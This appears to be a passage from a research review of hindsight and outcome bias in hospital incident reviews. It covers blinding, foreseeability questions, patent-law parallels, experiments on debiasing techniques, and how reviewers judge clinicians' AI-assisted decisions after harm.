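With staged disclosure, a reviewer judges the case before and after learning the outcome, and the two judgments may differ. If the issue is whether a doctor acted reasonably, the first judgment deserves more weight, and a reviewer who changes it should have to give a reason. Suppose the reviewer approves of a discharge, learns that the patient died of a ruptured artery, and then points to a low blood pressure reading in the original file. The reading was available to the doctor, so this may be a genuine correction. But the reviewer noticed it only after knowing what to look for, just as radiologists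 find more faint nodules when they know which part of the lung to search. The coordinator could give the same file to another reviewer who doesn't know the outcome and see whether that person considers the reading important.

### Evidence from scientific journals

Journal peer review provides randomised evidence from working reviewers, although the outcome is a research result, not an injury. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from an association of science editors, describes a 2010 trial by Emerson and colleagues at two orthopaedic journals. They wrote two versions of a fictitious clinical trial report, one with a positive main finding and one with no difference between the treatments. Both versions had identical methods and the same deliberate errors. Of 238 reviewers who received one version at random, 210 returned a review.

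| | Positive finding | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers found about twice as many errors in the paper with the disappointing result. They seem to have searched harder for faults, or to have been more willing to call something a fault, when they did not like the result. If incident reviewers do the same, they will list more errors in a file about a death than in one about a recovery, even when the care was identical.

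No third group received the paper without its results, so the trial measured how results influence reviewers but did not test whether withholding them helps. Some journals use results-blind review, in which they remove the findings from a completed study before sending it to reviewers. A registered report goes further, because reviewers assess the question and the planned methods before the researchers have collected any data. The journal then agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

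In psychology, registered reports contain negative findings far more often than ordinary articles do. This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of blinding the reviewers. Researchers choose which studies to submit this way, and may choose those with less certain hypotheses. The promise of publication also removes their incentive to look for a positive result.

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) identified 52 published experiments in working review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies, and concluded that interventions often changed how reviewers or authors behaved but had little effect on the main judgments. This is a reason for caution about any change to a review procedure. However, evaluations did change depending on who was reviewing and which information was prominent. Removing the result from a file changes the information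 reviewers see, so it has a better chance of changing their judgments than advice or training does.

### Recognisable cases, wider lessons and cost

A severe case may be impossible to disguise. In a small department, everybody knows which patient died after a routine operation and will recognize the case even if the file contains no names. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a 1990 trial at a medical journal, shows that concealment can fail even among strangers. For each of 127 manuscripts, one of two reviewers received a copy without the authors' names or institutions. The blinding succeeded for only 73% of reviewers, although reviews of the blinded manuscripts were still of somewhat higher quality (3.5 against 3.1 on a five-point scale).

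Reviewers from another hospital are less likely to recognise a case. The coordinator can ask each reviewer afterwards whether they recognised it and how they thought it ended. If reviewers predict a death just as often for the comparison cases, the file probably did not reveal the outcome.

Sometimes a reviewer will correctly predict a death because the patient's condition was visibly getting worse. Blinding has still worked in these cases, because the reviewer saw the danger in the same readings the staff had, without knowing the outcome. The prediction gives the review the evidence it needs that the danger was foreseeable.

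A more basic objection is that a hospital cannot learn how to prevent a harm without knowing what the harm was. Blinded reviewers may be able to judge whether it was reasonable to delay a drug, but not whether the delay killed the patient. The outcome is also legitimate evidence of how risky a procedure is. Blinding therefore suits reviewers who are assessing a person's decision, while investigators looking for causes need the complete record. With staged disclosure, the same reviewers can assess the decision first and then look for causes.

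The comparison cases can also contribute to learning. When the coordinator draws them at random from ordinary work, they can include some in which the care was poor but the outcome was good. If several reviewers criticise the care of a patient who recovered, the hospital has found a risk before it caused an injury.

Preparing the case material is probably the largest practical obstacle to blinding. Robinson and Mehta consider blinding impractical in most medical disputes because of the nature of medical records. Radiology is an exception because the dispute usually concerns a scan that another radiologist can read. The fetal tracings can also be reread, but a decision that depended on a conversation or on how ill a patient looked leaves a less complete record.

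AuntMinnie's article gives prices for the simplest kind of file, a set of scans. In about 2013, the company charged $2,500 to build the set and send it to one expert, and $150 for each extra report from another radiologist. Five reports on the same set would have cost $3,100, or $620 each, plus the experts' own fees. Most of the expense is in preparing the file, so a hospital that has already paid for one blinded review can add more reviewers cheaply, and it should do so given how often the New Zealand readers disagreed.

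## Do structured questions about what was foreseeable help?

In many incident reviews, a hospital cannot hide the outcome because the record reveals it or the reviewers already know the case. The hospital can still choose which questions the reviewers answer. If the only question is whether the care was acceptable, each reviewer decides what to look at and what standard to apply, and the outcome can influence both choices. A foreseeability question, about what the decision-maker could have known and expected at the time, is narrower. Hospitals and investigators also use related questions about the process of care, the likely behaviour of colleagues and the reasons for an action.

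All of these questions direct attention to the period before the harm, but the person answering still knows the outcome. A reviewer who thinks a death was obvious in advance can tick "foreseeable" on a form as easily as write it in a letter. Structured questions alone may therefore standardize how reviewers record their judgments without reducing hindsight bias.

### Questions about the process of care

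In some hospitals, a screener looks at each case before a physician reviews it. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends that the screener write questions about the process of care in that case. For example, the screener might ask whether the internist should have adjusted the patient's potassium level immediately instead of four hours later, or whether the surgeon should have arranged a CT scan before the operation. Generic questions, such as whether the staff failed to consider an important diagnosis, are supposed to be less useful.

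The technique targets outcome bias by directing reviewers to rate specific actions rather than the result. According to the Credentialing Resource Center, it also saves time and ensures that reviewers address the reason for the review. The article reports no test of these benefits.

A specific question can also introduce hindsight. Suppose a screener knows that the patient's heart stopped, searches the record for a cause, finds the four-hour delay and asks about it. The reviewer then does not have to judge how prominent the potassium result was among everything else the internist saw that day. The radiologists who knew which lobe of the lung to search found more real nodules there, but they also reported more that did not exist. A pointed question could have the same effect on someone reading a file. It would be safer to ask what each test result called for and how soon, and to have the questions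 written by someone who has not read past the decision.

### Would a colleague have done the same?

The substitution test asks whether a comparable colleague would have acted in the same way as the person under review. The psychologist James Reason included it in a decision tree for separating blameworthy acts from honest mistakes. In the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he argues that people will report errors only if they trust that most errors will go unpunished. Aviation organisations that had begun to distinguish blameworthy acts from honest mistakes judged about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events as culpable.

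Britain's National Health Service has used three versions of the tree. The first was the Incident Decision Tree, which a hospital approved in 2004. It appears in a policy from that hospital, published by the Thirlwall Inquiry as *Guidelines for the Conduct of Formal Investigations*. NHS England replaced it with *A just culture guide*, and the current version is its *Being fair tool* (2025). All three also include a "foresight test". The table paraphrases the main questions.

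| Version | Substitution test | Foresight test |
|---|---|---|
| Incident Decision Tree | Would someone else in the profession, with similar qualifications and experience, do the same in similar circumstances? | Did the person depart from protocols? Were the protocols available, workable, intelligible, correct and in routine use? Did the person take an unacceptable risk? |
| Just culture guide | Are there signs that comparable peers would do the same? | Did protocols or accepted practices apply? Were they workable and in routine use? Did the person knowingly depart from them? |
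| Being fair tool | Does the investigation indicate that comparable peers would have done the same? | Does the investigation identify protocols or accepted practices that apply, and find that they were workable and reflected accepted practice? |

The substitution test is mainly a safeguard against blaming one person for a problem with training, staffing or equipment. If most colleagues would have made the same choice, disciplining one of them will not protect the next patient. NHS England's current tool tells managers who answer "yes" to continue with the wider investigation, while those who answer "no" or "unsure" must next consider the person's training, background and supervision. NHS England says the earlier guide reduced "unconscious bias", by which it meant unequal treatment of different staff groups, but it gives no measurements to support this.

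The test might also reduce hindsight bias a little, since the imagined colleague does not know the ending. Fischhoff set students almost the same task in 1975, asking them to guess how others who had not read the ending would answer, and most of the bias remained. People who know something find it very hard to imagine how the same evidence looks to someone who does not. In an experiment that the legal scholar Gregory Mandel describes in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, people who tapped the rhythms of well-known tunes predicted that listeners would identify the tunes 50% of the time, but the listeners did so only 3% of the time.

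Asking real colleagues avoids this difficulty. The 31 radiologists who read the disputed spine scan without knowing about the lawsuit in effect served as the substitutes in a substitution test. A manager could easily have guessed wrong about which injuries they would report. The current NHS wording refers to what the investigation indicates, which is an improvement only if the investigators have consulted colleagues who don't know the outcome.

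The questions in the foresight test are now about rules, not about what anyone could have foreseen. This has one advantage, which is that a protocol written before the harm stays the same whatever the outcome. However, reviewers already know what went wrong when they choose which protocol applies, and that knowledge may affect whether they think the protocol was workable. The oldest version was more exposed to hindsight because managers had to decide whether the person took an unacceptable risk.

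Protocols also give little guidance on many clinical judgments, such as how worried a doctor should be about a headache. For these, reviewers need to ask what was foreseeable. They could list the outcomes that staff had reason to expect and estimate how likely each was, using only the known complication rate, if there is one, and evidence dated before the decision.

### Why did the action make sense?

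Accident investigators often ask why an action made sense to the person who took it. NHS Wales' *A guide to a just culture* quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who advised investigators to understand what people did "and the reasons why it made sense to them". This approach is based on local rationality, the idea that people usually act sensibly given what they know, want and notice at the time. If a nurse did not respond to an alarm, an investigator would ask what the alarm meant to the nurse, how many other alarms were sounding and what else needed doing, rather than why the nurse ignored it.

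Asking what was foreseeable targets the habit of reasoning backwards from the accident. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that investigators who merely retrace someone's decisions from the outcome can miss both the uncertainty that person faced and important lessons. That is a good argument for asking the question, but not experimental evidence that asking it makes investigators less biased. Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, call the remedies proposed for the courts relatively ineffective, partly because it is hard to conceal the outcome from expert witnesses.

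Staff who answer an investigator's questions also know the outcome. A nurse may remember a vague unease as a clear warning, or may forget having felt it. Investigators should therefore compare what staff say with records made at the time, such as alarm logs and timestamped messages.

The question also does not supply a standard of conduct, since a reckless decision may have made sense to the person who made it. It is better for finding causes than for judging fault. New South Wales law does supply a standard, under which a professional is not negligent if peers in Australia widely accepted the conduct as competent at the time, unless the court considers their opinion irrational. But the expert witnesses who tell the court what peers accepted usually know how the patient fared. Hugh and Dekker consider hindsight's influence most pervasive in this assessment. They add that the anaesthetists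 in Caplan and colleagues' experiment were more willing to give a verdict at all when the injury was severe.

### Foreseeability questions in patent law

Patent law is the best-studied parallel. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious, before the application, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Everyone who decides whether an invention was obvious has already seen it, so courts have spent decades developing structured ways to make that decision.

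Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested several of them on mock jurors. The jurors read about a field of technology, its earlier inventions and a problem an inventor was working on, all based on real patents challenged in court. The foresight group read only this, while the hindsight group also read a sentence that revealed the invention.

For a product that taught baseball skills, 34% of the foresight group thought a solution was obvious, compared with 71% of those who knew the invention. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. The baseball figures include data from an identical experiment that Mandel published in 2007. Mandel considers the effect larger than in other legal judgments, where knowing the outcome changed the decisions of 24% to 34% of people. But the gap was 37 points for the baseball product, only slightly above that range, and 31 points for the lure, which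 is within it.

Some jurors also received one of the remedies that American courts use:

- An instruction described hindsight bias and told jurors to avoid it.
- The framework from the Supreme Court case *Graham v. John Deere* has jurors establish what earlier inventions existed, how the new one differs from them and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field was. They then decide whether the invention was obvious.
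- Under the suggestion test, an invention that combines known elements is obvious only if something taught, suggested or motivated the combination. The Supreme Court later rejected strict use of this test.

None of them significantly reduced the bias. The *Graham* framework is the closest to a hospital review form. A plausible explanation for its failure is that the first three questions are about documented facts, but the answers don't settle the last question, which is whether the invention was obvious. Mandel points out that the Supreme Court itself has examined the facts carefully in such cases and then simply announced its conclusion. A hospital form has the same problem if it covers the patient's symptoms, the test results and the staff on duty, and then asks whether the death was foreseeable.

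The gap between the groups may not be entirely error. People who see a simple solution learn something about how hard the problem was, much as reviewers in Hedden's argument can learn something about the evidence from a bad outcome. The foresight group also had to judge whether some unknown solution would be obvious, while the hindsight group judged a particular one. The participants were mock jurors rather than patent examiners, whose technical training might slightly reduce the bias, though Mandel's later comparison of real patent decisions only tentatively supported that idea. These are reasons to doubt the exact size of the effect, but the remedies still failed to bring the two groups reliably closer.

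*Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), a patent law blog post, discusses dividing the decision into stages. Jurors would start with the earlier inventions and the problem, which the post compares to European practice. Examiners at the European Patent Office identify the closest earlier technology, define the technical problem the invention solves and ask whether a skilled person would have solved it that way.

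The last step is the "could-would" test. The examiner has to find something that *would* have prompted a skilled person to arrive at the invention by changing or combining what already existed, in the hope of solving the problem. Showing that the person *could* have done so is not enough. Suppose fishing lures and small rattles were both well known. Anyone could have combined them, but the combination is obvious only if there was a reason to try it, such as an earlier report that noise attracts fish.

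Incident reviewers could use the same distinction between "could" and "would". A doctor could nearly always have ordered another scan, so the reviewer should have to cite the entry in the record that would have prompted a competent doctor to order it. In the substitution test, the two words have the opposite effect. Reason's version, as summarised by Vietnam Airlines, is whether an equally motivated, competent and qualified person "could" have done the same, and almost any honest mistake passes. The NHS versions use "would", which is stricter on the staff.

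The could-would test resembles the American suggestion test, so Mandel's results are a reason not to assume that it works. European examiners may use it better than lay jurors would, because they have technical training and must give written reasons. But they define the problem after reading about the invention, and a problem worded with the solution in mind can make the solution look obvious. A screener who writes questions after reading about a death can make the same mistake.

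### Agreement between reviewers

Structured forms may also help if they make reviewers more consistent. *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) describes a form that divides a hospital stay into admission, initial management and later management. For each phase and for the care overall, the reviewer writes a short explicit judgment and gives a score from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 6 (very best care). Forty physicians used the form on 1,566 sets of notes from 20 English hospitals, each reviewing the care of 30 to 40 patients with lung disease or heart failure at their own hospital.

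The physicians usually gave scores that matched their comments, so another reader could see why they reached a verdict. But only one physician reviewed each set of notes, so the 1,566 reviews don't measure agreement between physicians. In an earlier stage of the project, two or three physicians independently scored the same notes, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

The physicians were not clearly harsher when the patient had died. They judged that care fell short of good practice for 18% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived. If a death did make criticism more common, the increase was probably at most about 5 percentage points, far less than the 31-point effect among Caplan's anaesthetists. This may be because the physicians assessed consecutive patients, 92% of whom survived, so the selection of a case did not imply that something had gone wrong.

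That comparison still does not test for outcome bias, because the two groups contained different patients. Those who died may have been sicker and received closer attention, which could have hidden a tendency among reviewers to judge their care more severely. An experiment would need to give reviewers the same notes with different outcomes.

The form also lets knowledge of the outcome influence the score. A reviewer gives the lowest score when a significant lapse had a potential or actual adverse effect on the patient, and a higher one when it had no such potential. A reviewer who knows that the patient died may see that potential more readily. One physician wrote that earlier intensive care and a particular drug "may have changed outcome", which is a reasonable thought about prevention but is little help in judging whether the staff should have acted sooner.

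Changing the response scale does not seem to improve agreement. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of recording whether better care could have prevented a death. Reviewers chose one of five answers, from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", and also estimated the probability from 0 to 100. Twenty-two doctors reviewed 191 British deaths and 13 reviewed 111 American ones, and many of the cases were reviewed several times. All the doctors were trained and followed a semi-structured form.

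The reliability of a single review was about 0.27 in the British data and 0.23 in the American data, and nearly the same on both scales. For the British deaths, only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the cases. The rest came from differences in reviewers' strictness and from inconsistent judgments of particular cases. In 9% of the British reviews, the reviewing doctor called the death probably or definitely preventable. After adjustment for the inconsistency, less than 1% of deaths were in those categories.

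Averaging several reviews increases reliability. If one review has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has a reliability of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Starting from 0.27, three reviews would give about 0.53, and it would take seven to pass 0.7. The causes of disagreement between reviewers are poorly understood, so it is hard to say what else would reduce it. In *Mortality Case Note Review Use for Hospital Care Quality Improvement*, Te (2021) found that the reviewers' attitudes did not significantly influence their ratings and that much of the variation remained unexplained.

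Reliable ratings can still be biased, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the reviewers share. Suppose reviewers who don't know the outcome would put the chance of preventing a death at 20% on average, and knowing about the death adds 15 points. Three reviewers who know might answer 10%, 35% and 60%, while a hundred would average very close to 35%. The larger panel's average is much steadier but still 15 points too high. Bias can even increase agreement if a shocking death pushes everyone toward the same harsh verdict. All of Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' reviewers knew that the patient had died, so even perfectly reliable ratings would have shown only what reviewers who knew about the death thought on average.

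### A checking tool that doctors liked

Another kind of structure is a cognitive forcing tool, which makes a doctor stop and check for likely errors before settling on a diagnosis. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America to solve online cases with or without one. The cases were designed to provoke biased reasoning, and the main measure was how often participants made the wrong diagnosis. The researchers also interviewed 20 doctors who thought aloud as they worked.

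The participants believed that the tool helped, but it did not improve their diagnoses, according to the summary by AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety. Other studies had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately after training in cognitive errors and how to avoid them. It also cites work by Sherbino, who found that training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

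This is only indirect evidence about incident review. The doctors were diagnosing a patient and did not yet know the answer, whereas a reviewer knows the outcome and has to set it aside. A prompt that fails to reveal a missed diagnosis could still help a reviewer reconstruct what a colleague knew, or the reverse. The trial is more informative about how to evaluate a new form. Doctors can sincerely approve of a tool that does not work, so a hospital should not rely on reviewers' opinions of the form. It could instead give the form to two groups of reviewers, show only one group the outcome, and check whether their answers are closer together than those of two similar groups, split the same way, who don't use the form.

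## Which technique does best when several are tested on the same case?

Published results for different techniques are hard to compare because each experiment used its own case, participants and questions. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) reviews two techniques that look impressive. When members of a Phoenix jury pool considered how a bankrupt company might have survived, the bankruptcy's effect on their ratings of its auditors fell by about two thirds. In a mock trial by Stallard and Worthington, 57% of jurors who knew the outcome found negligence, compared with 29% of those who did not. When the defence lawyer ended by asking jurors not to second-guess the defendants, the first figure fell to 37%, removing over 70% of the difference.

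Kamin and Rachlinski found a similar gap in their trial about the drawbridge, but the judge's warning removed almost none of it. A lawyer's appeal may work better than a judge's warning, or the results may differ because the cases and jurors did. Kneer and Skoczen reduced this difficulty in comparing techniques by testing three of them on the same case. They ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 members of the public, recruited online.

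### The farmer and the flood

Five of the experiments used a story about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She has taken precautions in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses overnight, severely injuring several workers and killing a worker and his two children.

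Participants answered six questions about the farmer:

- **Objective probability:** how likely was a flood from an objective point of view?
- **Subjective probability:** did she have good reasons to believe there would be no flood?
- **Recklessness:** was she aware of a substantial risk?
- **Negligence:** should she have been aware of one?
- **Blame:** how blameworthy was she?
- **Punishment:** how much punishment did she deserve?

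In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending, and those who read about the deaths judged the farmer more harshly on every question. Kneer and Skoczen then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on one answer can be explained by effects on others. The results were consistent with the flood making people think the farmer had less reason to feel safe, so that they considered her more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Once the analysis accounted for those two answers, the ending had no significant remaining effect on blame.

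Objective probability and negligence explained only about a third of the effect on punishment, and the rest seemed to come directly from the deaths.

The direction of the chain is partly an assumption, because someone who already blamed the farmer could have raised their estimate of the risk to match, even though participants always answered the questions in the same order, starting with probability. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) provides some independent support. The researchers varied how carelessly a man confronted a suspected intruder and how badly the confrontation ended. Perceived negligence again accounted for most of the outcome's effect on blame, and in the second experiment the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

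Nobes and colleagues add that it may be reasonable to infer negligence from the outcome, because an accident is some evidence of carelessness when nobody has described the person's precautions. Hedden makes a similar argument about hindsight bias.

### Three techniques on one case

Kneer and Skoczen tested the techniques as follows:

- **Estimating the risk first:** 175 people answered the two probability questions before learning the ending, then answered all six questions.
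- **Showing a second ending:** 321 people took part. Some read both possible endings and learned which one had happened, while the others read only one ending.
- **Stating the risk:** 169 people read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness said there had been a 5% chance of a flood that year.

The table shows the outcome effect as Cohen's *d*, the gap between people who read about the deaths and people who read that nothing happened. Two columns show results without a technique because the second-ending experiment had its own comparison group.

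| Question | No technique (first experiment) | Risk estimated first | Expert states 5% risk | No technique (second-ending experiment) | Second ending shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 | over 0.45 | not significant |
| Subjective probability | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 | over 0.45 | not significant |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 | over 0.45 | not significant |
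| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 | over 0.45 | not significant |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.22 | 0.44 |

All three techniques seem to help, and Kneer and Skoczen conclude that the expert's figure works best. But these numbers can vary considerably by chance. In the two columns without a technique, the effect on blame was 0.70 in one experiment and 0.94 in the other, even though the story and questions were the same. That difference is larger than the difference between any two techniques on blame.

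Showing that a technique works requires a significant interaction between technique and outcome, meaning that the gap in judgments between the endings is reliably smaller with the technique than without it. Estimating the risk first produced no significant interaction on any question. Showing a second ending produced one for subjective probability, recklessness, negligence and punishment, but not for objective probability (*p* = .26) or blame (*p* = .07), even though the outcome's effect on blame fell by about half.

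Kneer and Skoczen also say that the expert's figure "cancels out the hindsight bias", because the remaining differences in probability and negligence were not significant. But with about 85 people reading each ending, the margin of error on each *d* is roughly ±0.3. The remaining effect on negligence could therefore be anywhere from zero to almost 0.6, which is about its original size.

Kneer and Skoczen got more reliable results by repeating all five experiments with a second story and combining the data. In the new story, a driver tests a newly repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. In one version no other cars are in sight, and in the other the driver hits a car and injures the person in it. Across both stories, the expert's figure reliably reduced the outcome effect on all six questions. The second ending reliably reduced it on every question except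 recklessness, and estimating the risk first did so only for subjective probability and punishment.

The stated risk and the second ending therefore have better support than estimating the risk first, but there is no good basis for choosing between those two. Kneer and Skoczen compared each technique with no technique, not with the others. The order also depends on the question asked. In the flood story, the outcome affected blame less with the expert's stated risk than with the second ending, but in both stories it affected punishment less with the second ending.

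The second ending is also easy to use. Participants only had to read it, whereas Gordon advised that people must write alternatives down for them to have an effect. Reading may have been enough partly because Kneer and Skoczen supplied an ending that was plausible and directly relevant.

However, the gap between the two groups may have narrowed because either or both of them changed their judgments. People who read about the deaths may have become more lenient after seeing that the river could have stayed low, and people who read that it stayed low may have become harsher after seeing that workers could have died. The effect sizes do not distinguish between these changes. Incident reviewers mostly see cases that ended badly, so the technique helps them only if it makes judgments of those cases less harsh.

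### Estimating the risk before learning the outcome

An estimate made before learning the outcome could anchor later judgments. A reviewer who had put the risk at 10% might find it harder to say afterwards that the harm was obvious. Kneer and Skoczen cite Karlovac and Darley (1988) as evidence that this helps, but Kneer and Skoczen's own results give it only limited support. In the speeding story, when people estimated first, the outcome had no significant effect on their judgments of probability or negligence, but its effect on blame was 0.68, compared with 0.52 without the technique.

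Kneer and Skoczen also cite Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial in support of their result, but the trial is not evidence about this technique because nobody in it estimated the risk both before and after learning about the flood. Kneer and Skoczen's experiments deserve considerable weight because they were preregistered and covered two stories, but they do not explain why Karlovac and Darley reached a different result.

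Participants estimated only the risk before learning the outcome, and judged whether the farmer was negligent or blameworthy afterward. People might hold more firmly to a full verdict given in advance than to a probability, but these experiments did not test that.

The weak result is also little evidence against staged disclosure, which keeps the first judgment on the record, because Kneer and Skoczen tested only whether a first estimate would protect a second judgment from the influence of the outcome.

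### Stating the risk

Giving people an expert's estimate of the risk works partly by telling them the answer, but over half of the participants who read that the risk was 5% still put the objective probability above 5%. Kneer and Skoczen suggest that making the figure more prominent might help.

The figure also has to be right. If the expert had said 40%, people who read either ending might have agreed that the farmer was negligent. The outcome effect would again have been small, but everyone would have relied on a false number. An expert who estimates the risk after the flood can also show hindsight bias, which then affects everyone who relies on the estimate. A complication rate or flood record from before the event is safer. Because experts' figures have so much influence, Kneer and Skoczen warn that courts should choose experts carefully, and suggest that such evidence should agree with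 the scientific consensus.

Knowing the accurate risk does not remove outcome bias. When Aiyer and colleagues replicated Baron and Hershey's bypass case, participants had to correctly answer a question about the 8% death rate before continuing, and the outcome effect was still large. Every participant was given the 8% figure, so the replication cannot show whether stating the risk made the effect smaller.

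Other kinds of information can fail in the same way. *Understanding outcome bias* (2019), an economics experiment in which participants judged people who worked for them, reports that luck influenced these judgments even though the participants could see exactly how much effort each worker had made. Two possible remedies, controlling what information people received and handing the judgment to an independent third party, were ineffective. An outside reviewer with no personal stake in a case can still be influenced by how it ended.

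### Judging two cases side by side

Most of the replication's participants said that outcomes should count in judging a decision. Kneer and Skoczen tested whether people still act on that view when they see both outcomes side by side. They gave 84 people both versions of the flood story, with a different name for each farmer, and asked them to rate the two farmers together.

On every question except punishment, more than 60% of participants gave the two farmers identical ratings. About 80% put the probabilities within five points of each other, and a similar share gave identical ratings for negligence. Only 49% thought the farmers deserved the same punishment. In the speeding story, 86% blamed the two drivers equally and 90% considered them equally negligent, but only 48% gave them the same punishment.

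Kneer and Skoczen conclude that the outcome effect on judgments of probability and negligence is an error by people's own standards, since most people do not think the outcome should matter once they compare the cases directly. They consider the evidence on blame more tentative. A minority blamed the unlucky farmer more, and the average difference was still 0.49. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery earlier found a similar pattern for blame. Most people judged the lucky and unlucky person alike, but there was a small average effect.

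Many people seem to endorse punishing someone more when the outcome is worse. Kneer and Skoczen suggest this is because punishment has purposes beyond moral judgment, such as deterrence. But seeing both cases also reduced the outcome's effect on punishment from 1.18 to 0.63, so people might not defend all of the original effect on reflection. In a hospital, reviewers may therefore agree that two doctors were equally careless and still recommend a heavier sanction for the one whose patient died.

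People may give two versions of a case the same rating and still privately think less of the doctor with the worse outcome. Seeing two nearly identical stories makes the purpose of an experiment fairly obvious, and people may want to appear consistent. Aiyer and colleagues note that some of Baron and Hershey's original participants repeated their rating of a case's earlier version because they remembered it.

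Comparing cases can also increase the influence of outcomes. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that employers who evaluated candidates together paid more attention to individual performance and less to group stereotypes. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) expected a similar benefit when participants compared a person who had fair intentions but a bad outcome with one who had selfish intentions but a good outcome. Instead, outcomes mattered more when participants judged the two together. People recommending how to divide funds between investment managers also showed more outcome bias when they evaluated the managers together.

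The design of the comparisons probably explains the difference. Kneer and Skoczen's two farmers behaved identically, so participants could easily see that only the outcome differed. The people in Sezer and colleagues' experiments differed in both intentions and results, and the results may have been easier to compare. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes helped participants who judged two people together.

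One of the four authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who collected their data, the other three authors say she was not involved in collecting data for any of these five experiments.

Real cases differ in many ways, so a hospital that pairs a death with a recovery is closer to what Sezer and colleagues studied. Showing the reviewer the same case with a second possible ending would be safer. If the hospital uses two real cases, the reviewer should compare what staff knew and did in each before learning how either ended.

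### How many people a comparison needs

Most experiments on these techniques are far too small to rank them. Detecting an outcome effect at all is fairly easy. Suppose the true effect is 0.39, the average for hindsight bias in Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists, and they use a 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately:

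*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. With *d* = 0.39, each group needs about 103 people, or 206 in total.

Now suppose the researchers want to know whether a technique halves the effect. They need four groups, with and without the technique and with each of the two outcomes. The difference they are looking for is only 0.39 − 0.195 = 0.195, and they have to calculate it from four averages instead of two, which doubles the 2 in the formula:

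*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.195² ≈ 825

Reliably detecting that a technique halves an average-sized bias takes 825 people in each of four groups, or 3,300 in total, which is 16 times as many as the simpler experiment needs. Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial had 76 people in three groups, and the neuropsychologist experiment had 194 people, so neither could reliably detect an effect of that size.

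Kneer and Skoczen had an advantage because their outcome effects were larger than average. But with 80 to 88 people in each group for the flood story, they had 80% power only if a technique reduced the gap by about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the entire original effect on negligence. They report power above 88% for these experiments, but that is the power to detect a medium outcome effect within one experiment, not a difference between two such effects.

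Ranking two useful techniques is even harder. If one removed half of an effect of 0.39 and the other removed three quarters, they would differ by less than 0.1. Researchers would need about 3,300 people in each of four groups, or 13,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

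## How are AI-assisted decisions judged after something has gone wrong?

In the experiments described so far, the people under review made their decisions without an AI system. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI system's output, such as a radiologist's report on a scan that software has already marked as normal. Someone who reviews the report later knows what happened to the patient and whether the AI was right, but the radiologist knew neither when writing it. To the reviewer, accepting a wrong result can look careless, and overriding a correct one can look like ignoring a warning.

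In diagnosis, the reviewer usually learns of the patient's harm and the AI's miss together, because the later discovery of a tumour shows both. In treatment, a patient can come to harm even when the AI's recommendation was right. If an AI system recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients but is still their best option, a patient's death does not show that the recommendation was wrong, just as it did not show that the physician in the bypass case had decided badly. A reviewer who infers from the death that the AI made an error, and then blames the physician for accepting its advice, is judging both the AI and the physician by the outcome.

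### One wrong clearance in 200

Suppose an AI system is wrong about 1 in every 200 scans it clears as normal. A radiologist who accepts 200 clearances is right 199 times on average, and the hospital has no reason to review those cases. It reviews the remaining one, in which the reviewer finds a visible abnormality and the signature of a radiologist who accepted the AI's result. This single case is very weak evidence of inattention, even though inattention is the obvious explanation. If the errors are independent, a radiologist who accepts 1,000 clearances has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of accepting at least one that is wrong.

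Automation researchers use "complacency" to mean insufficient checking of a system that usually works. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can establish complacency without a standard for how often the operator should have checked. A person with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some signals. They write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

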